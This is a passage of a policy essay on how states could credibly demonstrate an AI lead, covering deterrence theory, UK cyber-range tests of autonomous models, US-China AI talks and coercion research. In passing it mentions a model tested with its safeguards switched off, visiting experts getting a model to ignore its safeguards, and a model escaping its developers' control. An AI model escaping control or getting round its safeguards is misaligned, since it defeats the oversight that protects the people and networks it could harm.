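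Wildeford also argues, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that MAIM lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM's red line is the point at which AI systems design their successors without human help. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines, since threats of retaliation seem to have discouraged cyberattacks on the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke a response.

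The reply makes a persuasive case that two states racing in secret may attack each other by mistake, even if neither has heard of MAIM. Its case that they could see enough to deter each other is weaker. Outsiders can observe a building full of chips more easily than they can tell how much of a laboratory's research people still do, so the proposed red line depends on inspections that rival states have not agreed to. The estimate of months or years is also a forecast, and a state that doubts it has a reason to act early.

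### What would the UK cyber test tell a foreign government?

An outside test avoids some of the problems with a company's own claims. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with a security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for a model to find.

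| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Models had improved a lot since April. Mythos Preview then broke through a small, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The two Astra models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive said it had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer.

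A foreign government would learn from the institute's public account that at least one American company has a model that can break into a carefully secured network cheaply and without human help. It would have good reason to check its own networks. The institute did not build the model, and its account is detailed enough for specialists to scrutinize.

The government would learn much less about a real attack from the result. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do, so a foreign government that bought access to that version couldn't repeat the test with it.

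Outside testers can also reach results that are hard to reconcile. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The UK institute found that the same model broke into the institute's hardened network in every run it finished. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and the setup error may explain some of the difference. A foreign defence ministry would have to decide which targets were more like its own systems.

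The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) covers only three models, all from OpenAI, so it does not measure an AI lead. The institute expects to test other companies' models later. Outsiders do not know how the best Chinese model would do. China might also be reluctant to rely on a test by Britain, a close American ally, although Britain has little to gain from inventing a result that alarms its own companies so much.

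### Mythos Preview and the reaction in China

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case so far of a company revealing an AI capability while withholding the model from general release. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling.

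Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented the arrangement as defensive, because other developers would soon have similar models and the people who maintain important software needed time to repair it first. Anthropic made no demand of any foreign government and did not threaten to use the model against anyone, so the announcement was not coercion. But the company also said that the United States and its allies needed to keep a "decisive lead" in AI and that it had discussed the model's offensive abilities with American officials. A suspicious reader in Beijing could take those statements as a warning.

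Outsiders had trouble judging Anthropic's claims. Schneier and Lie complained that the company had shown a "highlight reel" without saying how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. Later reviews by independent security firms address part of the first complaint.

According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, the Chinese technology press mostly responded with grudging respect. Few commentators openly doubted the model's ability, but some questioned Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined the company collecting "protection money" from firms that wanted their software defended. It also expected that if the best models stopped being public, Chinese companies would find it harder even to learn how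 they worked. A technology blogger thought the safety concerns were genuine but that Anthropic was also using them to justify high prices and gain control over its customers.

Analysts in China for the market research firm IDC were more alarmed. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same software as their foreign counterparts. Companies in Anthropic's defensive programme could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws, while Chinese companies had to look for them on their own. The analysts saw exclusion from the programme as a threat in itself, because it could leave China exposed for longer.

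By August, Chinese officials reportedly shared the unease. The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reported that they thought models like Mythos could become offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes. They were considering sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a restricted list if Washington acted against Chinese ones, but had no immediate plans to do so.

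The report relied on unnamed sources and appeared a month before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States, when Chinese officials might have wanted Washington to hear their complaint about access. If the report is accurate, Chinese officials took the capability seriously though they couldn't test the model themselves. The repairs to widely used software and Washington's decision in June to cut off foreign access, among other things, could have persuaded them by then.

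China is not reported to have conceded anything because of Mythos, and nobody had asked it to. Its officials wanted access to the model and prepared ways to retaliate. The Next Web points out that those measures would have had little effect on Anthropic because the company does not operate in China.

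## How could a state leading in AI demonstrate its advantage?

A government that wanted a rival to recognise its AI lead could offer better evidence than a company's announcement. Ideally, the evidence would be hard for a weaker state to fake, disclose few secrets, reach only the intended governments, and stay true long enough to matter in a negotiation. None of the six methods in the table meets all four criteria.

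| Method | Could a weaker state fake it? | What it gives away | Who sees it | How long it stays true | Tried for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public feat with a checkable result | Hard, unless people or a borrowed model helped | The result, and the fact that it is possible | Everyone | Months, until other models can do it | Yes, by companies |
| Supervised access for the rival's experts | Very hard | Some of the model's answers and weaknesses | The rival | Months | Proposal only |
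| Neutral tester using the rival's problems | Hard, if the tester is honest | A score, and more to the tester | The rival and the tester | Months, but the tester can repeat it | Only with the tester's own problems |
| Private briefing | Easy, without other evidence | Whatever the leader chooses to show | One rival, unless it leaks | Until either side's models change | No public case |
| Sealed document opened later | Easy until it is opened | Almost nothing until it is opened | Everyone | Permanently, but only about the past | Yes, by companies |
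| Military or industrial results | Hard, but AI may not be the cause | The effect, and sometimes the method | Everyone | Often years | Not as proof of an AI lead |

Public feats are the easiest to check. Anybody with an old copy of FreeBSD can try the attack that Mythos Preview wrote. But a feat proves little once other countries' models can do the same. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper about how AI affects signals, explains that a difficult piece of thinking is evidence of ability only if it takes less able people more effort, so it stops being evidence once AI makes it equally easy for everyone.

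If AI halves the cost of a demonstration for both strong and weak states, the demonstration still distinguishes them, but only when less is at stake. In the earlier example, a missile test cost a strong state 4 and cost a weak state 15 to fake. Halving those costs gives 2 and 7.5, so a weak state would now fake a test to win a prize of 10. The best open-weight model is also only about three months behind the leading models, so a feat that only one country can perform in January may be possible for anyone by April.

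A leading state could instead let a few of the rival's experts use its best model for a day in a guarded room, where they could ask a limited number of questions and couldn't take the answers away. The experts could make up questions on the spot, and quick replies would make it hard for hidden human specialists to write the answers. But the experts might also find a way to make the model ignore its safeguards, and their questions would show the leading state what their government worries about.

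A neutral tester could keep the rival's experts from accessing the model and keep the leader from seeing the rival's problems until the test began. The UK's AI Security Institute has the necessary skill, but Britain is an American ally and the institute has used its own tests. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry repeated its view that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Beijing might therefore prefer a UN tester, but governments would first have to set one up and give it experts and computers.

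A private briefing is only as convincing as the evidence that comes with it. The leading state might do best to disclose something its rival can check, such as a flaw in the rival's own network.

A sealed document can later show how long a state's lead was, though it doesn't help much in a crisis. Suppose that in January a state publishes the hash of a document describing a research result, and its rival announces the same result in June. By releasing the document, the state can prove that it had the result at least five months before the announcement. If it does this several times, the rival has more reason to believe that the next hash also stands for a real result.

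Military and industrial results show that a state can put its AI to use. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with security experts, cites Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, who says that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compares a force that can't absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. A better drone or a more productive factory addresses doubts about whether a state can use its AI, but the improvement may come more from better batteries or managers than from AI.

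Such results also take time, and a leader may prefer to work on them quietly. Pruet and colleagues warn that a discovery made inside a small data centre may be impossible to see from outside. They propose measuring how much AI output a country can produce at a given quality, and how quickly it could redirect its computers to national use in an emergency. A rival could learn from these figures how much AI a country can run, but it would still need a way to check them.

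### A test on the rival's own problems

Suppose state A leads in AI and state B doubts it. The two governments agree on a test through a closed channel.

1. B's experts write 60 new, harmless problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One asks for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, another for a delivery schedule that beats a stated cost, and another for a program that must pass tests B keeps hidden.
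2. B tries the problems on every public model and discards the 20 that one of them solves. Otherwise A could simply pass the questions to somebody else's model.
3. B gives its own best system, which may be secret, 24 hours to work on the remaining 40. It solves 8.
4. B sends the 40 problems to A at noon. A must return its answers by noon the next day.
5. B checks the answers and finds that 30 are right.

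If A's system were no better than B's, it would have about a one in five chance of solving each problem. Assuming that success on one problem doesn't affect the others, its chance of solving at least 16 would be about one in 340, and its chance of solving 30 would be practically zero, so B can rule out luck.

B can also compare A's score with its own secret system's score, which A can't do. B still can't tell how many months of lead a score of 30 against 8 represents, or whether A held back a better system.

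A gives away little if it returns short answers without the reasoning behind them. B would also show A how good its own system is if it chose only problems just beyond that system's ability. B can hide this by including some problems that its system can solve easily and others that B expects nobody to solve.

The 30 answers don't show how much computing power A used. Pruet and colleagues point out that since 2024 models have been able to solve many otherwise impossible tasks by spending more computing power on reasoning. Suppose A's model solves a particular kind of problem in only 2 percent of attempts, but A can recognise a correct answer. With 100 attempts at each problem, the model will succeed at least once on about 87 percent of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). B can't distinguish this model from one that usually gets the answer right on the first attempt.

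The difference would matter in a war if A had to carry out thousands of such tasks at once. To test whether A could, B could send 4,000 problems instead of 40 with the same deadline. If A needs 100 attempts for each, it would have to make 400,000 attempts in a day. But B would have to write far more problems, and A might not want to reveal how many computers it has. Hidden tests, like those for the program in the example, are an easier safeguard because A can't use them to pick out the attempt that worked.

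A's human experts may also have helped. A short deadline makes it harder for them to solve the problems unaided, since two weeks of specialist work can't usually be done overnight, but they could still guide the model. B could ask for some answers within minutes or send observers. It may also decide that the help doesn't matter, because A could use the same experts in a war. Spying is a more serious problem, since A would have had more than a day if it had stolen the questions in advance. B can guard against this by randomly changing important details just before it sends the questions.

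B must then judge whether success on harmless problems indicates military strength. B has some reason for concern because Pruet and colleagues find that improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other skills have tended to arrive together. If that continues, whoever reaches one important level of ability first will probably reach many others first. But they also describe "spiky" AI, which is exceptionally good in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. A could therefore excel at B's puzzles but be poor at planning a naval operation.

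The two states could make the test more like war. B might build a copy of one of its military networks and challenge A to break in. A's success would alarm B much more than a delivery schedule would, but the test would reveal A's methods of attack and what B defends. It therefore makes sense to start with harmless problems, even though they prove less about what B fears.

No two rival governments have publicly reported a test like this, in which one government writes a challenge for the other. Private companies and the UK institute have tried parts of it, such as using new problems and hidden answers.

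### What a demonstration costs an AI leader

A rival can learn from a model's answers without seeing its weights, by training a weaker model to imitate them. This is called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, says it has been a major reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. On one public leaderboard, the gap fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of the change came from distillation, and Chinese developers have made their own advances.

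Distillation usually needs many answers, so 40 short ones would be little help to a rival. A public release would give the rival far more to copy. Closed tests and supervised access are therefore better, provided that the leader limits the number of questions and withholds the model's reasoning.

Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaisons inside AI companies and arrange a period of exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release. That might help American forces keep their lead, but it would not deter a rival that didn't know about the models. To use the advantage as a threat during that period, Washington would have to demonstrate it.

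If the demonstration uses a flaw in the rival's software, the rival can fix that flaw, but the leader keeps the model that found it and can look for others. A leader in AI may therefore be able to carry out more demonstrations than the owner of a single cyber weapon. This advantage will shrink if the rival then uses its own models to search all its software. Each repair also leaves fewer flaws for the leader to find.

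A demonstration can also make theft more attractive. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy and run the model without the kind of manufacturing knowledge needed to copy a stolen missile. A government planning a demonstration would be wise to secure the model first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important of its priorities. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, as some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security.

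The rival may also decide to race harder. Its officials can use a foreign success to argue for more chips, more money or fewer safety tests, much as Americans did after Sputnik. A leader that demonstrates a three-month advantage may therefore shorten it. Showing the results privately may avoid stirring up the rival's public, but the officials who control the rival's budget will still know.

### Signals about intentions

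Proof that a state has a strong model doesn't show how the state will use it. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies could make their intentions believable. It applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. Most of its examples reveal little about how capable a state's models are.

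| Kind of cost | An example from the study | What it reveals about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Publicly promising to test models | Almost nothing, since a weak state can promise too |
| Sunk costs | Building large test facilities | Some money and expertise |
| Instalment costs | Keeping track of how data centres use AI chips | Something about computing power, if outsiders can check |
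| Reducible costs | Investing in models that people can understand more easily | Something about the models, if outsiders can examine them |

These signals could still help with assurance. Spending on safety tests and outside checks might make a state's promise of restraint easier to believe, although a state could also test a model carefully before using it in an attack.

CSET also examines how companies release language models, including Anthropic's decision to delay its first Claude model until another company had released a similar product. CSET interprets the delay as a costly signal of restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. But holding back a model to show restraint also makes it harder for foreign governments to see how advanced the company's AI is.

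CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) discusses an article by CSET researcher Owen Daniels about President Biden's executive order on AI and the need for clear signals. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a rival now has good reason to doubt that such an order will outlast the president who signed it. Governments also have more ways to gather evidence about capability than in 2023, because the UK's AI Security Institute now tests leading models and publishes detailed results.

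The study recommended rehearsing crises with competitor nations to reduce misunderstandings, which the United States and China could now do in their official AI dialogue. It also said that messages are more credible when companies and their governments agree. The court fight between the US government and Anthropic must have made American messages about the company's models harder to interpret.

### What inspectors could and couldn't show

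A rival will also want to know what a state isn't doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an August article in War on the Rocks, presents the history of nuclear inspections as a warning to anyone designing checks on AI. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

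Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres would keep records that are hard to alter. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

Such records could show how much computing power a state had used, but not how good the resulting model was. They might also reveal how its developers work. Daley adds that as AI gets better at analysing the records, inspectors will catch more violations but also learn more secrets. States may then hide more, and critics at home may use the resulting doubt to demand still more inspection. Cryptographic methods could limit what the records reveal, but the governments would still have to agree how much uncertainty to accept.

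A leader has less reason to join this arrangement than to demonstrate a successful test. It can choose its best result for a demonstration, but under regular monitoring the rival would also see when the lead was shrinking. Daley argues that a state that expects its lead to become decisive has no incentive to accept monitoring. The arrangement is more plausible when neither side is sure that a lead will last.

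### The US–China channel

The United States and China have begun to build closed channels where they could exchange some of this evidence. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they formally agreed to set up the dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

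Washington and Beijing announced the dialogue in very similar statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". The incident channel raises more practical questions. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

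On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that one aim of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. Sharing methods would reveal much less than showing each other a model, but Chinese experts who understood how an American laboratory ran its tests could better judge the results it published. The two sides could also use the dialogue to agree on rules for a challenge like the one with 40 problems.

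Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

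Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither country should let AI launch a major military operation on its own. This is an assurance about how the two countries will use AI, and each government would find it hard to check whether the other was keeping it. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to stay ahead, and Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit.

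Neither government has announced using the dialogue or the incident channel to show the other what its best models can do. The incident channel would be a poor choice for such a demonstration. An honest warning that a model has escaped its developers' control and broken into foreign networks would also reveal what the model can do, so a government might hesitate to send it. If one side used such warnings to demonstrate its capabilities, the other might treat the next real accident as a threat.

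## When does a revealed advantage make rivals resist or strike first?

A rival may believe the threat behind a demonstration and still refuse to give way, because it doubts the assurance that it will be left alone if it complies. If it expects each concession to bring another demand, it gains little by conceding. If it expects to be much weaker next year, it may decide to fight while it still has a chance.

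### Fighting today for fear of tomorrow

When the balance of power is shifting, states find it especially hard to trust each other to keep a deal, and this commitment problem can lead to war. Suppose states A and B have to divide a territory that will yield an income of 1 a year for ten years. The winner of a war would get all the remaining income, and the war would cost each side 1. This year each has an even chance of winning, but both know that a new weapon will raise A's chance to 0.8 next year.

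If B attacks now, it expects 4 (0.5 × 10 − 1). If it waits, A can give it at most 1 this year, which is the whole year's income. After that, B could expect only 0.8 from a war (0.2 × 9 − 1), so A will leave it no more than 0.8. Waiting gives B at most 1.8, so it attacks.

Both would do better by sharing the income equally for ten years, which would give each of them 5. A would promise this today. But next year A could expect 6.2 from a war (0.8 × 9 − 1) and only 4.5 from keeping its promise, so B has no reason to believe the promise.

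B's move is a preventive attack, in which it strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 fits this description. A small shift in power does not always lead to an attack. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.55, B could get up to 4.05 by waiting, slightly more than it expects from fighting now.

In the example, B attacks because it learns about A's weapon before the weapon is ready. If A had waited a year to reveal it, B would have expected so little from a war that it would have given way. For a state, revealing a weapon it will soon have is therefore riskier than revealing one that already works. A demonstration of AI may reveal both present and future capabilities, because a rival that sees a working model will also expect stronger ones to follow.

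### How often do compellent threats succeed?

Strong states often fail to get what they demand. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) found 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41 percent. He left out wartime threats and cases where a state had already seized what it wanted.

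The table shows how many threats succeeded under different conditions. The challenger is the state making the threat.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the challenger spend more on its military than the target? | 59 of 163 (36%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Did only the challenger have nuclear weapons? | 6 of 33 (18%) | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Did the challenger mobilise troops or hold conspicuous manoeuvres? | 81 of 162 (50%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |

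Challengers that displayed their forces succeeded four times as often as those that didn't, which fits the theory of costly signals. But states with larger military budgets did worse than those with smaller ones, and having nuclear weapons didn't seem to help.

Sechser warns that these simple comparisons do not replace a fuller analysis. A weak state may make a threat only when it is almost sure the target will comply, while a strong one may demand more. The nuclear figures are also poor evidence about nuclear threats, because only one of the six successes, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis, plausibly involved the possible use of nuclear weapons.

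### Why do strong states fail?

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that weak states resist strong ones partly to protect their reputations. A state that gives in once looks easy to coerce and may face another demand. The challenger could make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return. But Sechser thinks powerful challengers are more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, so they offer too little.

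Sechser's later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, models a target that may be tough or weak, meaning that a war would cost it a little or a lot. Suppose a challenger has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over something worth 1, and the war would cost a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.3. In a single dispute, a weak target would concede up to 0.9.

Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a second dispute over something equally valuable. If a weak target gives in during the first dispute, the challenger learns that the target is weak and will demand 0.9 in the second. If the target fights, the challenger will mistake it for a tough one and demand only 0.7. The weak target therefore gains an extra 0.1 on average by fighting, so it will concede no more than 0.8 in the first dispute.

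Strength also encourages a challenger to take risks. In a single dispute, the challenger can demand 0.7, which either kind of target would accept, or 0.9, which only a weak one would. If a war would cost the challenger 0.2, the larger demand is the better choice as long as the chance of facing a tough target is below 40 percent. If a war would cost it only 0.05, that threshold rises to 57 percent. A stronger state's threats can therefore fail more often even when it has made no mistake.

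Sechser illustrates his argument with the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a border farther from Leningrad, to protect the city from a German attack. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Finland eventually gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro offer a simpler explanation for such refusals in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They think the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it might as well keep what it has, whereas in Sechser's account it resists to discourage later demands. Either explanation fits Finland's choice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year.

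Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, and that a strong state needs a reputation for restraint to compensate. They tested this by asking Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. Respondents found China's threats more believable and its assurances less so when it was more powerful, while a history of restraint made its assurances more believable. The experiment supports their reasoning about how people judge a powerful rival, but it can't show how many of the failures in Sechser's data came from weak assurances.

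American policy towards Iraq and Libya shows why a target might worry that giving in won't keep it safe. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States did not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his banned weapons. That year Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, agreed to dismantle his nuclear programme after seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government.

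Another explanation, from the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, is that the United States can now use force with so little sacrifice that its threats reveal little about its resolve. Sechser reviews her book in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* and objects that her comparison rests on only 19 cases. If three doubtful Cold War successes count as failures, American threats succeeded 27 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. Sechser also lists scholars who think the United States demands too much, such as a change of government.

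### Could a leader in AI promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to AI. Patell and Guest define powerful AI as systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks, and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. Some writers think powerful AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest are far from sure that this is possible, but a rival may still attack if it fears that it is.

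A state can't prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive state has even more reason to spend it. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 20 to a restrained state, but 100 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive state will pay for any signal that the restrained one can afford, so neither sunk costs nor instalment costs can show which kind of state is spending.

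A public promise constrains a government only if breaking it would harm that government. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States gained from the breach. Foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a country so powerful. Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders can change their minds once they have the power, or lose office to people who never agreed with it.

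The table sets out the main options that Patell and Guest consider.

| Option | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives some evidence of American aims | Talk is cheap |
| AI trained to respect other states' sovereignty | It would refuse to help attack their survival | Training is unreliable, and the owner could undo it |
| Chips that block dangerous capabilities | The AI could not design certain weapons | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
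| Restrained officials and more oversight by Congress | A surprise attack would be harder to order or more damaging politically | Officials and their aims can change |
| Assets held by a third party | The United States would lose them if it attacked | It might take them back by force |
| Weapons that fire only in response to an attack | They could not strike first | Someone might fool the sensors, and other weapons might have no such limit |
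| Systems that shut down after a first strike | An attack would damage American power | A false alarm could trigger them |

The last three options are speculative. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host country could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest think the United States could start on the first four options soon, though the chip technology would need time. They don't expect any of these four to be enough alone, but several together might be.

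A rival would also have to check that the United States had no hidden AI systems without these limits. Attempts to reassure rivals can also alarm them. If Washington tightened oversight of secret weapons programmes because of AI, they might conclude that new AI-designed weapons were on the way.

### Why does uncertainty help?

In one of Patell and Guest's models, a rival would lose *c* from a war now and *V* from American domination later. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is greater than *c*/*V*. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, it attacks when it thinks the chance is above 20 percent.

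Whether a rival strikes first depends partly on how likely it thinks the United States is to gain a decisive advantage and use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival would attack if it put that chance above 20 percent. It sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if it is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to threaten the rival's survival. The overall chance is 12.5 percent, so the rival waits. If it becomes certain that the advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, the overall chance rises to 50 percent, and the rival attacks. To prevent this, Washington would have to persuade the rival that the chance of the advantage being used this way was no more than 20 percent.

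An American promise not to exploit a lead is hardest to make credible when the lead is certain, because the rival's response then depends entirely on whether it trusts American intentions. If the rival has other doubts, such as whether the lead is real, modest reassurance may be enough. The promise may also not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

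### Would a rival really attack?

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, among the writers who think preventive conflict most likely. They place Burdette and colleagues, who argue that AI probably won't cause the next big war, at the other extreme.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that a lead of several months in AI could give a state a massive advantage and provoke strikes on its AI infrastructure. The United States already seems to lead by a few months, and China hasn't bombed American data centres. But the same lead could matter far more if AI became much more powerful or began to improve itself quickly.

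In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, there will be no single moment when a rival must attack or lose everything. He also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He proposes that each country promise not to attack the other's AI projects and protect its own so well that an attack would achieve little.

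China's reported reaction to Mythos Preview fits Mazarr's view, since Chinese officials wanted access to the model and considered sanctions. But the model didn't threaten China's survival, so the case is a weak test of what China would do if it feared for its survival. Mazarr accepts that a sudden, obvious breakthrough could change how governments behave.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is less confident that rivals would hold back. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would take action against American AI projects, and if it acts, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI development by at least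 six months.

That is not the probability of war, because the actions Delaney considers range from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and his 25 percent covers cases in which the United States gives way. His figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States doesn't back down, which seems the likelier path to war. These are one analyst's judgements about a technology that doesn't yet exist, but they show that someone can think an attack on AI projects quite likely without expecting a war.

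### When proof of strength undermines a promise

Suppose the United States demonstrates its AI to make a threat more believable to the rival that put each of the three chances at 50 percent. The rival now thinks it 90 percent likely that a decisive advantage is possible, and 90 percent likely that the United States will get one. Its view of American intentions hasn't changed, so it still puts the risk of misuse at 50 percent. But its estimate of the chance of domination rises from 12.5 to about 40 percent, twice the level at which it would attack. To avert an attack, the United States would have to persuade it that the risk of misuse was below about 25 percent.

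A narrower demonstration might be safer. To make a limited threat believable, a state may only have to show that it can shut down one kind of radar, not that it will soon be able to disarm everyone. But because AI tends to improve at many skills at once, a rival may infer more than the state meant to show. The rival may also respond without attacking or giving in, as Khrushchev did when he put missiles in Cuba after the Americans exposed Soviet weakness.

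A record of restraint would help the leader, but it gives a rival only limited evidence of how the leader would act if other countries couldn't retaliate. The United States could cite every time it kept its word to a weaker state, but it made those choices when retaliation was still possible.
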